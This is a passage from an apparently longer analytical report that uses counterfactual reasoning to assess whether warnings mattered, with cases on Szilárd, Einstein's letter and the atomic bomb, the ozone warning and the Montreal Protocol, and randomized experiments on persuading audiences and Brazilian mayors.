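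Lebow's own criteria still help to weed out bad counterfactuals. One is that the changes needed to bring about the starting point should not undermine the rest of the story. A counterfactual in which Richard Nixon wins the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost, and then bombs the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 may break this rule. A president that aggressive would probably have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, the Soviet Union would not have had a communist Cuba in which to place missiles.

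Reiss (2009), in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, raises a different objection, that historians who use the method find difference-makers rather than causes. A difference-maker is an event without which the outcome would have been different. When an outcome is overdetermined, an event can be a cause without making a difference. An event can also seem to make a difference without being a cause, because of how the historian removes it. In one study of whether Britain could have avoided the Second World War or improved its course by confronting Hitler in 1938, the counterfactual prime minister is someone like Winston Churchill instead of Neville Chamberlain. But Churchill would probably also have rearmed the country faster, so the better result might have come from rearmament rather than confrontation.

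Reiss does not conclude that historians should give up the method, because they usually want to know how much a person or policy mattered, and for that they need difference-makers. Historians studying warnings need them for the same reason. But the Churchill example shows why it matters what a historian removes. Szilárd worked out the most efficient layout for a nuclear reactor, with lumps of uranium spaced through a material that slows neutrons. Removing Szilárd from history to estimate the effect of his warnings would also remove that discovery, so the estimate would wrongly credit the warnings with the discovery's effects.

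### What sways expert judgment

Tetlock and Lebow ran experiments on how foreign-policy experts judge the Cuban missile crisis. In one, they asked experts when some kind of peaceful ending became inevitable and when every more violent ending became impossible. These are the same moment, so the answers should have matched. According to Lebow, the experts gave systematically different answers, and thought it more possible that events could have gone differently when asked about the violent endings.

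In another experiment, one group of experts judged how inevitable the crisis was. A second group first read about three points at which it could have taken a different turn, and a third group also read arguments for why each turn was plausible. The more detail the experts received, the more open the outcome seemed to them.

Lebow regards this as a useful cure for hindsight bias, but it works by exploiting another bias, the tendency to think vivid scenarios are likely. In an earlier experiment by other psychologists, people who read about how a patient's life might go after therapy rated those futures more probable, even after learning that the descriptions were hypothetical. The experiments show that detail changes people's judgments, but they don't show how much detail makes those judgments most accurate.

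Two experts with the same documents may also disagree about whether a warning changed the outcome because they disagree about how history works. In a survey of specialists in international relations, those most committed to general theories were the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals and the most likely to think of later events that would have returned history to its actual course. That could be prejudice, or a reasonable use of what they believed they knew.

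A historian biases the comparison by writing ten pages about how the world would have differed without Einstein's letter and one sentence about the possibility that nothing would have changed. Testing rival counterfactuals against each other, as Levy advises, gives some protection against this bias, provided the historian treats both with similar care.

### The secret patent

*Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) recounts that Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on, releasing enormous energy. Szilárd had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war and saw at once that this could mean a bomb. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936, because it could stay secret only if a government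 office held it.

The philosopher Toby Ord and the researcher Katja Grace have both assessed what Szilárd achieved. Grace wrote a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI and wanted to check the popular story that Szilárd had predicted a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. According to MIRI's *New report*, Grace found it unclear whether Szilárd meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to alert the military, and concluded that it did neither. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) also finds that the patent had very few strategic consequences.

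Szilárd's purpose in seeking a patent is puzzling because patents normally make inventions public. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a 2014 conversation with a historian of nuclear secrecy, Grace asked whether Szilárd expected German scientists to avoid nuclear weapons because someone had patented them. Szilárd later wrote, "I did not want this patent to become public", which suggests that his purpose was secrecy, though later accounts of motives are not always reliable.

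If Szilárd had not patented the chain reaction but had still kept quiet about it, almost nothing would have changed. The patent played no part in Britain's recognition of the bomb's importance, and other countries could not read it. After news of fission spread in early 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week.

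If Szilárd had instead published the idea in 1934, physicists might well have ignored it. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called atomic power "moonshine" until his death in 1937. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934 and mentioned it to a colleague, but little came of it before the discovery of fission. However, Fermi's team in Italy was already splitting uranium atoms that year without realising it. A published description of what to look for could have helped somebody notice, and Germany would then have had several more years to build a bomb before the war ended.

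Szilárd himself saw this danger. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad not to have begun his search for a chain reaction in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first. Ord, however, says that Szilárd began experiments to find a suitable substance, but they were very difficult because he did not know about fission. If he had found one, the foresight that made him worry about the bomb would have helped to create it. Keeping quiet probably made no difference, but if it did, it most likely lowered the danger, and the patent added hardly anything to that effect.

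### Keeping fission research out of the journals

Szilárd heard about fission in January 1939 and decided to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie not to publish anything about chain reactions, but a bad cold delayed him. Removing the cold is an ideal minimal rewrite because it is a small change that is easy to imagine. It probably would not have affected the outcome, however, because Joliot-Curie refused the request when he did receive it.

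Fermi also wanted to publish. In March, after a long argument with Szilárd and Edward Teller in New York, he deferred to the majority and agreed to hold back the American papers. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. The April article showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and the war office started a secret project. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to begin weapons programmes.

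If Joliot-Curie had agreed to keep quiet, those programmes might have started later, but the delay would probably have been short. Three people had reached the basic idea within a week, and many laboratories could study fission. For a longer delay, everyone who could measure the neutrons would have had to stay silent, and Szilárd had no power over most of them.

According to MIRI's summary, the secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's refusal, but Ord describes two later successes. In one, Szilárd persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well for slowing neutrons, which helps a reactor to work. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks that withholding Fermi's result probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water.

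The claim depends on several steps. Without Szilárd, Fermi would very likely have published, since he wanted to. German scientists would then have had to read his paper and believe it over their own measurements. This is much less certain, because they apparently did not notice when Soviet scientists published correct figures for graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940. The Germans would also have needed large amounts of unusually pure graphite, and a working reactor would have had to lead to a bomb before Germany's defeat. The German programme did not try the best reactor layout until February 1945, and it had lost many of its best scientists to Nazi persecution. A Fermi paper might have attracted more attention than the Soviet one, but the probability that all these steps would have happened is well below 41%.

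The other success concerned plutonium. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilárd a draft showing how to turn common uranium into a new element that could fuel a bomb. Szilárd saw that chemists could separate this element from uranium, which would avoid the hardest part of making a uranium bomb, and Turner agreed to delay publication. But German scientists worked out the same idea in July, so the secrecy kept it from them for at most about two months.

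The physicists' secrecy may have done more to slow the Soviet Union, which learned about plutonium only in 1943, from spies. Even that is doubtful, because an American team had published a closely related discovery in 1940, and Soviet scientists did not use it until their spies pointed them to plutonium.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. British scientists had made the same mistake about graphite as the Germans, and did not learn of it until the Americans told them. Soviet physicists noticed that prominent Americans had stopped publishing, and correctly guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. Grace judges that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. The evidence about graphite and plutonium seems to support this judgment, although Szilárd had reason to fear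 a greater danger at the time.

### Einstein's letter and the British report

Szilárd, with help from Teller and Eugene Wigner, persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. Physics World gives the usual account, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace and Ord both give less flattering accounts.

The letter had an immediate effect. In October 1939 the government set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, which paid for some early experiments but then made very slow progress. Ord calculates that the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Grace concludes that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

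Much of the impetus for that came from Britain. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had fled the Nazis, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. An earlier French estimate had been in tons. They warned in a secret memorandum that Germany might build such a weapon, and argued that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". The British government responded by creating the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

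The committee sent its findings to the United States, where Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two urged officials in Washington to act on them. The American programme got a large budget, top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves, in September 1942.

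The MAUD report owed nothing to Einstein's letter, so it would very likely have existed without it. This badly damages the third claim in the four-step story, that stalled American research would have delayed the large programme by a year or more. American researchers had not even considered the right design for a uranium bomb until the British told them about it. If the probability of that claim falls from 80% to 20%, the probability of the whole story falls to

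0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10.

The 20% is a guess, but it would have to be much higher to make the letter decisive.

Other countries provide a check on the first claim, that Roosevelt would not have acted in 1939. Germany and the Soviet Union had official programmes that year, Britain followed in 1940, and Japan had a moderately large one from 1941, all without a letter from Einstein. The comparison is imperfect because these governments were responding to the same published research, and sometimes to each other. Still, it suggests that without the letter, some part of the US government would have taken up the subject within a year or two.

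The strongest argument that the letter helped the programme is that the early experiments gave the Americans a head start on reactors, which they needed to make plutonium. Without that head start, the plutonium bomb might have come later. But the first bomb dropped on Japan used uranium, which did not come from a reactor. The letter may also have slowed the programme. Without Briggs's committee, the MAUD report might have gone straight to scientists who understood its importance, though another official might just as easily have filed it away.

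Oliphant's trip probably made more difference than the letter, and the counterfactual in which he stayed at home requires only a very small change to history. Somebody else might have made the journey later, since the British wanted American help and could see that they were not getting it. But even a few months' delay would have mattered, because the programme finished only days before Japan surrendered. Szilárd himself said after the war that if Congress knew the true history, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant.

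Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have built a bomb during the war without British help. Groves was less consistent. He called the help "helpful but not vital" but also said that without active British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

### Lower or higher danger

Whether the letter reduced the danger depends on which danger is meant, and on whether we judge by what people knew in 1939 or by what they learned later. Szilárd feared that Germany would be the only country with atomic bombs. Ord considers that a serious threat even in hindsight, because Germany started early and had the industrial capacity, having spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans did on the Manhattan Project. Preparing an American bomb was a reasonable precaution, but it also carried a risk, since signs of American work slightly accelerated the German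 programme.

Germany never came close to a bomb, so the precaution prevented nothing. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." The American programme produced the bomb that killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima by the end of 1945. Soviet spies in the American and British programmes also brought the Soviet bomb forward by an estimated one or two years.

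The letter's share of the blame for this depends on how much it accelerated the American programme. If the MAUD report would have produced much the same programme at much the same time, the letter deserves little credit for guarding against Hitler or blame for Hiroshima. People who call the letter a triumph or a catastrophe assume that it made a large difference. If it did speed up the American bomb, then in hindsight it raised the danger. Levy would not trust a counterfactual about further consequences, such as the length and intensity of the Cold War.

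Physicists also warned during the war about what the bomb would do to the world afterwards. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Ord says Roosevelt liked the plan but Churchill rejected it. He points out that, in retrospect, the plan had little downside because Soviet spies already had the secrets. That also weakens the case that it would have worked, since it would have offered Stalin something he already had. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender on fully stated terms. The petition never reached him because it went through James Byrnes, who opposed it. Its main effect was on the signatories, as Groves took action against Szilárd and dismissed many of the others.

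Grace and Ord agree that the patent achieved nothing and that the uranium committee was ineffective. Ord credits Szilárd with the largest role in getting the US government involved, and concludes that the atomic scientists had "some notable successes" but did not obviously do good overall. Grace distinguishes getting the government involved from getting it to build a bomb, and credits Szilárd only with the former. Grace's distinction is more useful for estimating the effect of a warning, because a committee that files reports away can be mistaken for a success.

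Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ord refers readers to Grace's report for a detailed analysis of the secrecy campaign and thanks Grace for comments, so the two assessments are not independent. Ord also acknowledges that his list of influential people favours those whose actions were easy to observe and turned out to have large effects. The list would omit, for example, a physicist who decided not to publish in 1939 and told nobody.

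## The ozone warning, examined by several methods

The warning about the ozone layer was public from the start, whereas much of the evidence about the nuclear physicists is in private conversations and secret committees. Researchers have used several methods to study what followed the ozone warning, but the results are hard to compare because each method involves a different hypothetical change to history.

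### From a chemistry paper to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as replacements for poisonous and flammable refrigerants. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

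The paper itself drew little public reaction, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021). The response began after a chemists' conference that September, where Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray. It grew quickly, as a timeline in Andersen, Rockström and colleagues' *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* shows. In November an environmental group petitioned for a US ban. In February 1975 an episode of the television comedy *All in the Family* featured the danger. By July, Oregon had passed a ban and four large companies had promised to remove CFCs from their sprays. Consumers in North America and Scandinavia boycotted the remaining products. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also passed bans.

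The response then stalled. World production of CFCs fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979, but rose to 1,170,000 by 1987 as other uses grew (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007, *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*). US industry blocked a 1980 proposal to freeze those uses. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast that steady production would eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7%, and the issue faded from public attention, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*.

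In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for shared research and set up a framework for later controls. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, soon known as the ozone hole. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) note in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat had proved far worse than scientists had forecast.

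In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required a 50% cut in five CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and added other chemicals.

### Patents before and after the treaty

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, among others, has argued that American manufacturers were already moving to safe alternatives before the treaty. If so, the treaty changed little. Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. The comparison group came from a US list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone.

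Dugoua first used difference-in-differences to compare the substitutes with 28 pollutants whose earlier trends most resembled theirs. After 1987, annual patents for the average substitute rose by about 21 more than those for the comparison group. The average substitute had previously received 5.4 patents a year, so the treaty appears to have raised patenting by about 400%, and articles by more than 500%. A synthetic control, made from a weighted average of pollutants, gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

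The first analysis implies 294 extra patents a year (21 for each of 14 molecules), while the synthetic control gives 84. Double counting probably explains much of the gap. The first analysis counts a patent once for each molecule it names, so 3,270 patents become 5,999 observations. For the synthetic control, Dugoua counted each patent once if it named any of the 14. The smaller estimate is a better guide to how much invention increased, and it is still a large effect.

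One rival explanation is that companies had developed the substitutes in secret and patented them once the treaty created a market. That should have produced a burst of applications in the months after September 1987. Dugoua found a gradual climb, and 43% of the later patents went to firms that had never patented a substitute before. DuPont and Allied, the two leading firms, probably had a head start, since they filed some influential patents within weeks of the treaty, but most of their patents came after 1989.

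Another possible explanation for the rise in patents is consumer pressure, which the ozone hole might have increased. Dugoua identified six substitutes with only industrial uses, such as cleaning electronic parts, and found that patents on nearly all of them also rose sharply. This is evidence against consumer pressure, but the hole could have affected patenting in other ways. Scientists firmly attributed the hole to CFCs in March 1988, which gave companies a reason to expect stricter laws whether or not they sold anything to the public. The estimate therefore includes any effect of that finding as well as the effects of the treaty, its later amendments and the national laws that put those amendments into force.

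### The flat years

Before 1987 there were few patents on the substitutes, and their number hardly changed from year to year. This is the most useful part of Dugoua's evidence for judging what the warning achieved by itself. By 1987 companies had known about the danger for thirteen years, and the US had banned the sprays nine years earlier. If the warning had been enough to start a serious search for new refrigerants and solvents, patents should have risen long before the treaty.

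Some companies began research in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. Patents may understate this early work. Mégie (2006), in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, puts spending on developing substitutes at $500 million a year between 1974 and 1978. Dugoua also took 12 of the 14 molecules from a report issued in December 1988, so the patent count would miss any that companies had tried and abandoned earlier. Both problems make the early years look less active than they were, but probably not by enough to hide a search as large as the later one.

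The flat trend is not evidence against the warning's effect on spray cans, because deodorant makers could switch to pumps, roll-ons or other propellants without inventing anything, and the 14 molecules were meant for foam, refrigeration and solvents. The trend also doesn't rule out that the warning contributed to the later inventions. If there would have been no treaty without the warning, the patents depended on both. The narrower conclusion is that fear of ozone loss changed products where a change was cheap, and that companies needed the prospect of binding rules before they would invest in changing the others.

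### Simulating the world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have estimated what the controls prevented by simulating a world without them, which they call the "world avoided". They choose a path for future emissions and calculate how much chlorine would reach the stratosphere. They then use a computer model to calculate how much ozone the chlorine would destroy and how the loss would change temperatures and winds, which affect ozone in turn. Finally, they compare the results with either the ozone layer before the damage or a second simulation that includes the controls.

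*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) assumes that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. In its simulation, global ozone falls 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics persists until about 2053, when the air has cooled enough for the reactions behind the Antarctic hole to begin there, and within five years almost none is left. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

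Actual near-global ozone in 2017–2020 was about 2% below its 1964–1980 average, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. A 2021 study led by Paul Young of Lancaster University extended the assumption of 3% annual growth in CFCs to 2100 and added a model of plant life. In that simulation, the science magazine Eos reported, CFCs warm the planet by an extra 1.7°C. Intense ultraviolet radiation also stunts plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide, bringing the total extra warming to 2.5°C. The warming due to plant damage is less certain because the researchers assumed that radiation harms all vegetation in the same way.

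The growth rate matters a great deal because it compounds. Production that grows by 3% a year increases tenfold between 1987 and 2065, while at 2% it increases less than fivefold. A 3% rate is defensible. Velders and colleagues point out that CFC use grew at about that rate after the aerosol bans, and that markets such as refrigeration tend to grow about as fast as the economy. But nobody can know whether that growth would have continued for another eighty years.

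### If nobody ever reacted

A more doubtful assumption is that people would have done nothing while all this happened. According to Eos, Young's simulation requires that humans never learn that CFCs harm ozone, even after the damage becomes obvious in the 2040s. That is hard to believe of a world with satellites and atmospheric chemists, where people would sunburn much faster than before.

Velders and colleagues write that without the Montreal Protocol, most ozone-depleting chemicals would almost certainly have entered the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because they warm the planet so strongly. Their scenarios leave this out. If growth of 3% had continued from 1987 only until 1997, production would have been 34% higher when controls began, rather than ten times higher. Kyoto's controls might have been late and weak, but even weak controls would have greatly changed the figures for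 2065.

The treaty's apparent benefit also grows with the length of the simulation. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that it had avoided about 0.17°C of warming by 2015–2024. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) cites 0.5–1°C by 2050, and Young's figure for 2100 is 2.5°C. The early figure is a fairly good estimate of what the treaty did because it assumes only a few decades without a response, whereas the figure for 2100 assumes more than a century of inaction.

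Estimates of lives saved have the same weakness. Andersen and colleagues quote a Canadian study's estimate that the treaty would prevent 1.3 million skin cancer deaths worldwide between 1987 and 2060. They also quote a US government estimate of 2.3 million deaths prevented in the United States alone, which covers everyone born there up to 2100.

World-avoided models are therefore best at showing how much was at stake, but they give only an upper limit on how much credit the treaty deserves.

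### A response that began in 1975

Willi and colleagues instead asked how much better things would have gone if the world had acted on the warning at once. They assumed that from 1975 manufacturers everywhere cut their use of the two main CFCs by 97% in sprays and by half in rigid insulating foam. They also assumed that better servicing of equipment cut production by another quarter, and that from 1980 HCFC-22, a less harmful chemical already on the market, replaced a fifth of the main refrigerant. They left the history of other ozone-depleting chemicals, such as halons, unchanged.

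They then calculated how much chlorine and bromine would have been available to destroy stratospheric ozone. The peak amount would have been about 20% lower over the mid-latitudes and 30% lower over the poles. The ozone layer would have recovered about 20 years sooner, and the Antarctic hole would have closed about 25 years sooner. The reduction in greenhouse gases between 1975 and 2000 would have equalled 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 16% of human carbon dioxide emissions in those years. Andersen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, put the gain in recovery time at only about 12 years, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

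Even with a faster response to the warning, the ozone hole would have formed, though it would have been smaller. CFCs last for decades and many products leak them slowly, so most of the gases that caused the hole were already in use before anyone warned about them.

Mégie considered a milder response and concluded that the hole could have been avoided. In that scenario, governments halve world production in 1978 and halve it again within a decade, which costs about 13% more than the real programme did. Chlorine levels off in the early 1990s at 1.9 parts per billion, just under the 2 parts per billion at which Mégie expects a hole to form. That margin is thin, and Mégie also accepts that cuts made in 1978 would not have affected the stratosphere before the mid-1980s. Antarctic stations were already recording unusually low ozone in the early 1980s, so Willi and colleagues' conclusion that the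 hole was unavoidable seems more likely to be right.

Willi and colleagues' scenario is more doubtful politically, because it has every government, rich and poor, acting within about a year on a theory that many scientists did not yet accept. This is a large departure from what happened, and they say they are not criticising the path governments took.

The scenario also seems to conflict with Dugoua's evidence. Many of Willi and colleagues' examples of feasible substitutions date from 1988 to 1990, when companies were responding to the treaty. In January 1989, for instance, carmakers and regulators announced equipment for recycling the coolant in car air conditioners. The conflict is limited, because sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976 and alternatives to them existed. Strict rules in 1975 might also have brought forward the inventions that followed the rules of 1987. The cuts in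 foam and refrigeration would still probably have taken longer than the scenario allows.

### The warning, the hole and the treaty

Velders and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the warning from that of the treaty. They built one scenario without the treaty and another with neither the 1974 warning nor the treaty. The table gives annual emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals in 2010, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

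| Scenario | Assumed yearly growth | Emissions in 2010 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| What was expected with both | None | 1.4 |
| Warning but no treaty | 2–3% from 1987 | 15–18 |
| Neither warning nor treaty | 3–7% from 1975 | 24–76 |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the boycotts and bans of the 1970s. It could be from 6 to 61 billion tonnes, which is too wide a range to be much use. The range is so wide because CFC production had been growing by more than 10% a year before 1974, and nobody knows how quickly that boom would have ended by itself.

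The estimate is firmer if it covers only the years up to 1987. If production had grown by 3% a year from 1974, it would have reached its actual 1987 level in about 1982, or in about 1978 if it had grown by 7%. On those assumptions, the early response held production back by roughly five to nine years. That delay was substantial, although production was still higher in 1987 than when the campaign about hairspray began.

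The effect of discovering the hole is harder to isolate. Governments agreed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, before the British report appeared in May. A Japanese scientist had reported low ozone over Antarctica in 1984, but few people had noticed. The convention therefore grew out of the original warning and the research that followed it. However, it contained no binding cuts, and the earlier attempt to extend controls beyond sprays had failed.

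The ozone hole very probably helped to produce the binding cuts of 1987, since it showed that large losses were already happening. It could hardly have done so alone, because scientists had not yet proved what caused it and the negotiators were relying on the theory that Molina and Rowland had published thirteen years earlier. Joe Farman, who led the British team that found the hole, suspected CFCs immediately because that theory existed. The warning and the hole were most likely both needed for a treaty as early as 1987.

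Testimony from the negotiations does little to clarify whether the US government was responding to Molina and Rowland's warning or to the ozone hole. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, recalled telling President Reagan, "We should take out an insurance policy". Andersen and colleagues take this as a sign that Shultz trusted Molina and Rowland. But Shultz was speaking more than thirty years afterwards, and the remark would fit a response to the hole equally well.

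Chance also played a part. Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled officials who opposed the treaty. Britain, the treaty's main European opponent, had just handed over the presidency of the European Community. Richard Stolarski, a chemist who worked on Newman's simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory, "I didn't think that the Montreal Protocol would work as well as it has".

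### Whether someone else would have warned

Other scientists were very close to the same discovery. In 1974 Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone separately published the finding that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone, as Donella Meadows recounted in Grist. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever made were still in the air. The remaining step was to realise that CFCs would carry chlorine into the stratosphere. With both findings in print and several groups working on ozone, another chemist would probably have done so within a few years.

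Lovelock wrote in 1973 that the presence of CFCs in the air posed "no conceivable hazard", but Andersen and colleagues list a 1971 publication of his as a warning that the gases were accumulating. This looks like the hindsight problem that Meyer and colleagues found in accounts of Rwanda, where later writers mistook information for a warning.

Finding the mechanism would not have been enough either. The 1974 paper had little effect until Molina and Rowland campaigned for a ban, and a more cautious discoverer might have published the chemistry without campaigning. Andersen and colleagues consider it impossible to know when other scientists would have been as confident and persuasive. Molina and Rowland therefore seem to have mattered more to the boycotts than to the science.

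The ozone hole puts a rough limit on how long a treaty could have been delayed without the early warning. The hole would still have appeared, probably somewhat earlier and larger because there would have been no bans on CFC sprays, and scientists would then have looked for its cause. In reality, they already had the theory and needed about three years to confirm that CFCs were responsible. Without the theory they might have needed several more years, and a treaty could have come in the early or middle 1990s.

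### What an earlier treaty was worth

The methods give the same order of events. Production figures and patents both show an early response confined mostly to sprays, followed by a much broader one after 1987. However, the methods measure different effects, and most of their figures cannot be added or averaged.

| Study | Imagined change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dugoua | No treaty, amendments or resulting laws | Patents and articles |
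| Newman and colleagues | No controls on the chemicals at any time | Ozone and ultraviolet radiation |
| Velders and colleagues | No treaty, or neither warning nor treaty | Emissions and warming |
| Willi and colleagues | Worldwide response from 1975 | Chlorine, recovery date and warming |

The studies also share authors. Four of the five scientists who wrote the 2007 paper on emissions helped write the paper on an early response, and Velders also worked on Newman's simulation. One of the four came from DuPont, the largest American maker of CFCs, and another from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Dugoua's evidence is more independent because it uses different data and a different method.

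None of these studies estimates how much the warning sped up the ozone layer's recovery, but the early-response scenarios allow a rough calculation. Willi and colleagues found that starting about 12 years sooner would have brought recovery forward by 20 to 25 years, or about two years for each year gained. Mégie calculates that each year of production at one million tonnes, close to the 1987 level, added about five years to recovery. If the warning brought the treaty forward by five years, it brought recovery forward by between 10 and 25 years.

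This is much less than saving two-thirds of the world's ozone, but it is a large benefit for a few years' head start. The estimate is probably too low, because without the early bans production would have been higher when the treaty came.

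## Experiments on whether warnings and evidence persuade

Molina and Rowland's warning soon reached the whole public, so researchers cannot compare people who heard it with similar people who did not. An experiment can create that comparison on a small scale by randomly choosing who receives a message. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in everything except the message. The control group, which doesn't receive it, then shows what the others would have thought or done without it.

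### What random assignment adds

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard on the danger of human extinction from AI, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 in favour of a real rise over changes that were equally likely to go up or down. Because the survey had no control group created by random assignment, it can't show how much of the rise the event caused.

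This is strong evidence that the answers rose, but not that the arguments caused the rise. Persuasive arguments would raise the estimates, but so would social pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The rise could be about equally likely under either explanation. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the matched sample, and those who disliked the talk may have been quicker to leave. The organisers could have separated these explanations much better by allocating seats by lottery and, a month later, surveying all applicants without mentioning the talk.

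Random assignment works best for studying the early steps between a warning and reduced harm, because researchers can show people a message and ask what they believe within minutes. Decisions are harder to study because officials are few and busy. Random assignment cannot measure effects on global harms such as ozone depletion, because the whole planet shares one ozone layer and there is no control group.

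### Research for Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, run with the national confederation of municipalities. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, and their elected mayors have considerable power over local policy.

The first experiment tested whether officials wanted research and believed it. The 764 participants, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would help children in their own municipality. They then received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give up some to learn the results of a real study of such a programme. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Chance partly determined who got the results, and some participants received them free, so the experiment also covered less eager officials. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates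 roughly a third of the way towards it on average, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but less than Bayes' theorem would suggest. One study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under simple assumptions, the officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight as the Jamaican study, relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times as much. They showed no general tendency to favour results that confirmed their beliefs.

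The second experiment measured whether research findings changed policy. At a convention in late 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% attended, compared with less than 1% of the others. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were using reminder letters. A mayor's attendance raised the probability that the municipality used them by about 10 percentage points.

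That figure is the effect of attending, not of being invited. The mayors who chose to attend were younger and better educated than the rest, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and attributed the difference to those who attended. Their estimate of 10.3 points for attending implies that the invitation raised use of the letters across the whole invited group by only about

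0.37 × 10.3 ≈ 3.8 points.

A similar campaign would probably have an effect closer to the smaller figure. The estimated effect of attending is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

The mayors may have adopted the letters because they learned that such letters existed, or because they took the session as a recommendation, rather than because of the evidence. But more than a year later, mayors' attendance still brought their beliefs about the letters' effect about 20% closer to the figure given in the session. It did the same for the beliefs of their municipalities' tax officials, so the information had apparently spread within local government.

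Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. The letters also offered mayors more revenue, which they already wanted. A warning about technology usually asks officials to give something up now for a benefit that may arrive under their successors, so we can infer little from the result about whether evidence would persuade a government to ban a profitable chemical. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect came from mayors who would have adopted the letters later anyway.

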